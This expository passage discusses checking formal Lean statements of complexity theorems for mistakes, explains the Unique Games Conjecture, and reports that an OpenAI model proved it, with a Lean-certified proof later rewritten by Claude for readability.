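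Its formal statement should be easier to read than that of ETH, because it counts arithmetic operations and needs no definition of a computer, but it could still contain mistakes. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A statement that covered this arithmetic would be false, so no proof of it would compile. A statement that ruled out only methods with at most n² operations would be more dangerous, because it could be provable but far weaker than the real theorem. Two separately written statements are unlikely to contain the same mistake, though one careful reader could also rule it out.

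Lean had certified a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before many readers could follow it. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns long lists of constraints that each link two variables, such as "x − y leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7", so that the value of one variable determines the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from lists in which hardly any can. The word "nearly" is essential because, if all the constraints can hold, one can easily find a solution by guessing the value of one variable and working out the rest.

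OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in the paper that Fortnow asked Claude to make more readable. Such a rewrite can hide a gap in the original proof, but the certificate had already established the theorem as the Lean file states it. A mistake in Claude's version could therefore mislead readers about why the conjecture is true without leading them to believe a false theorem.
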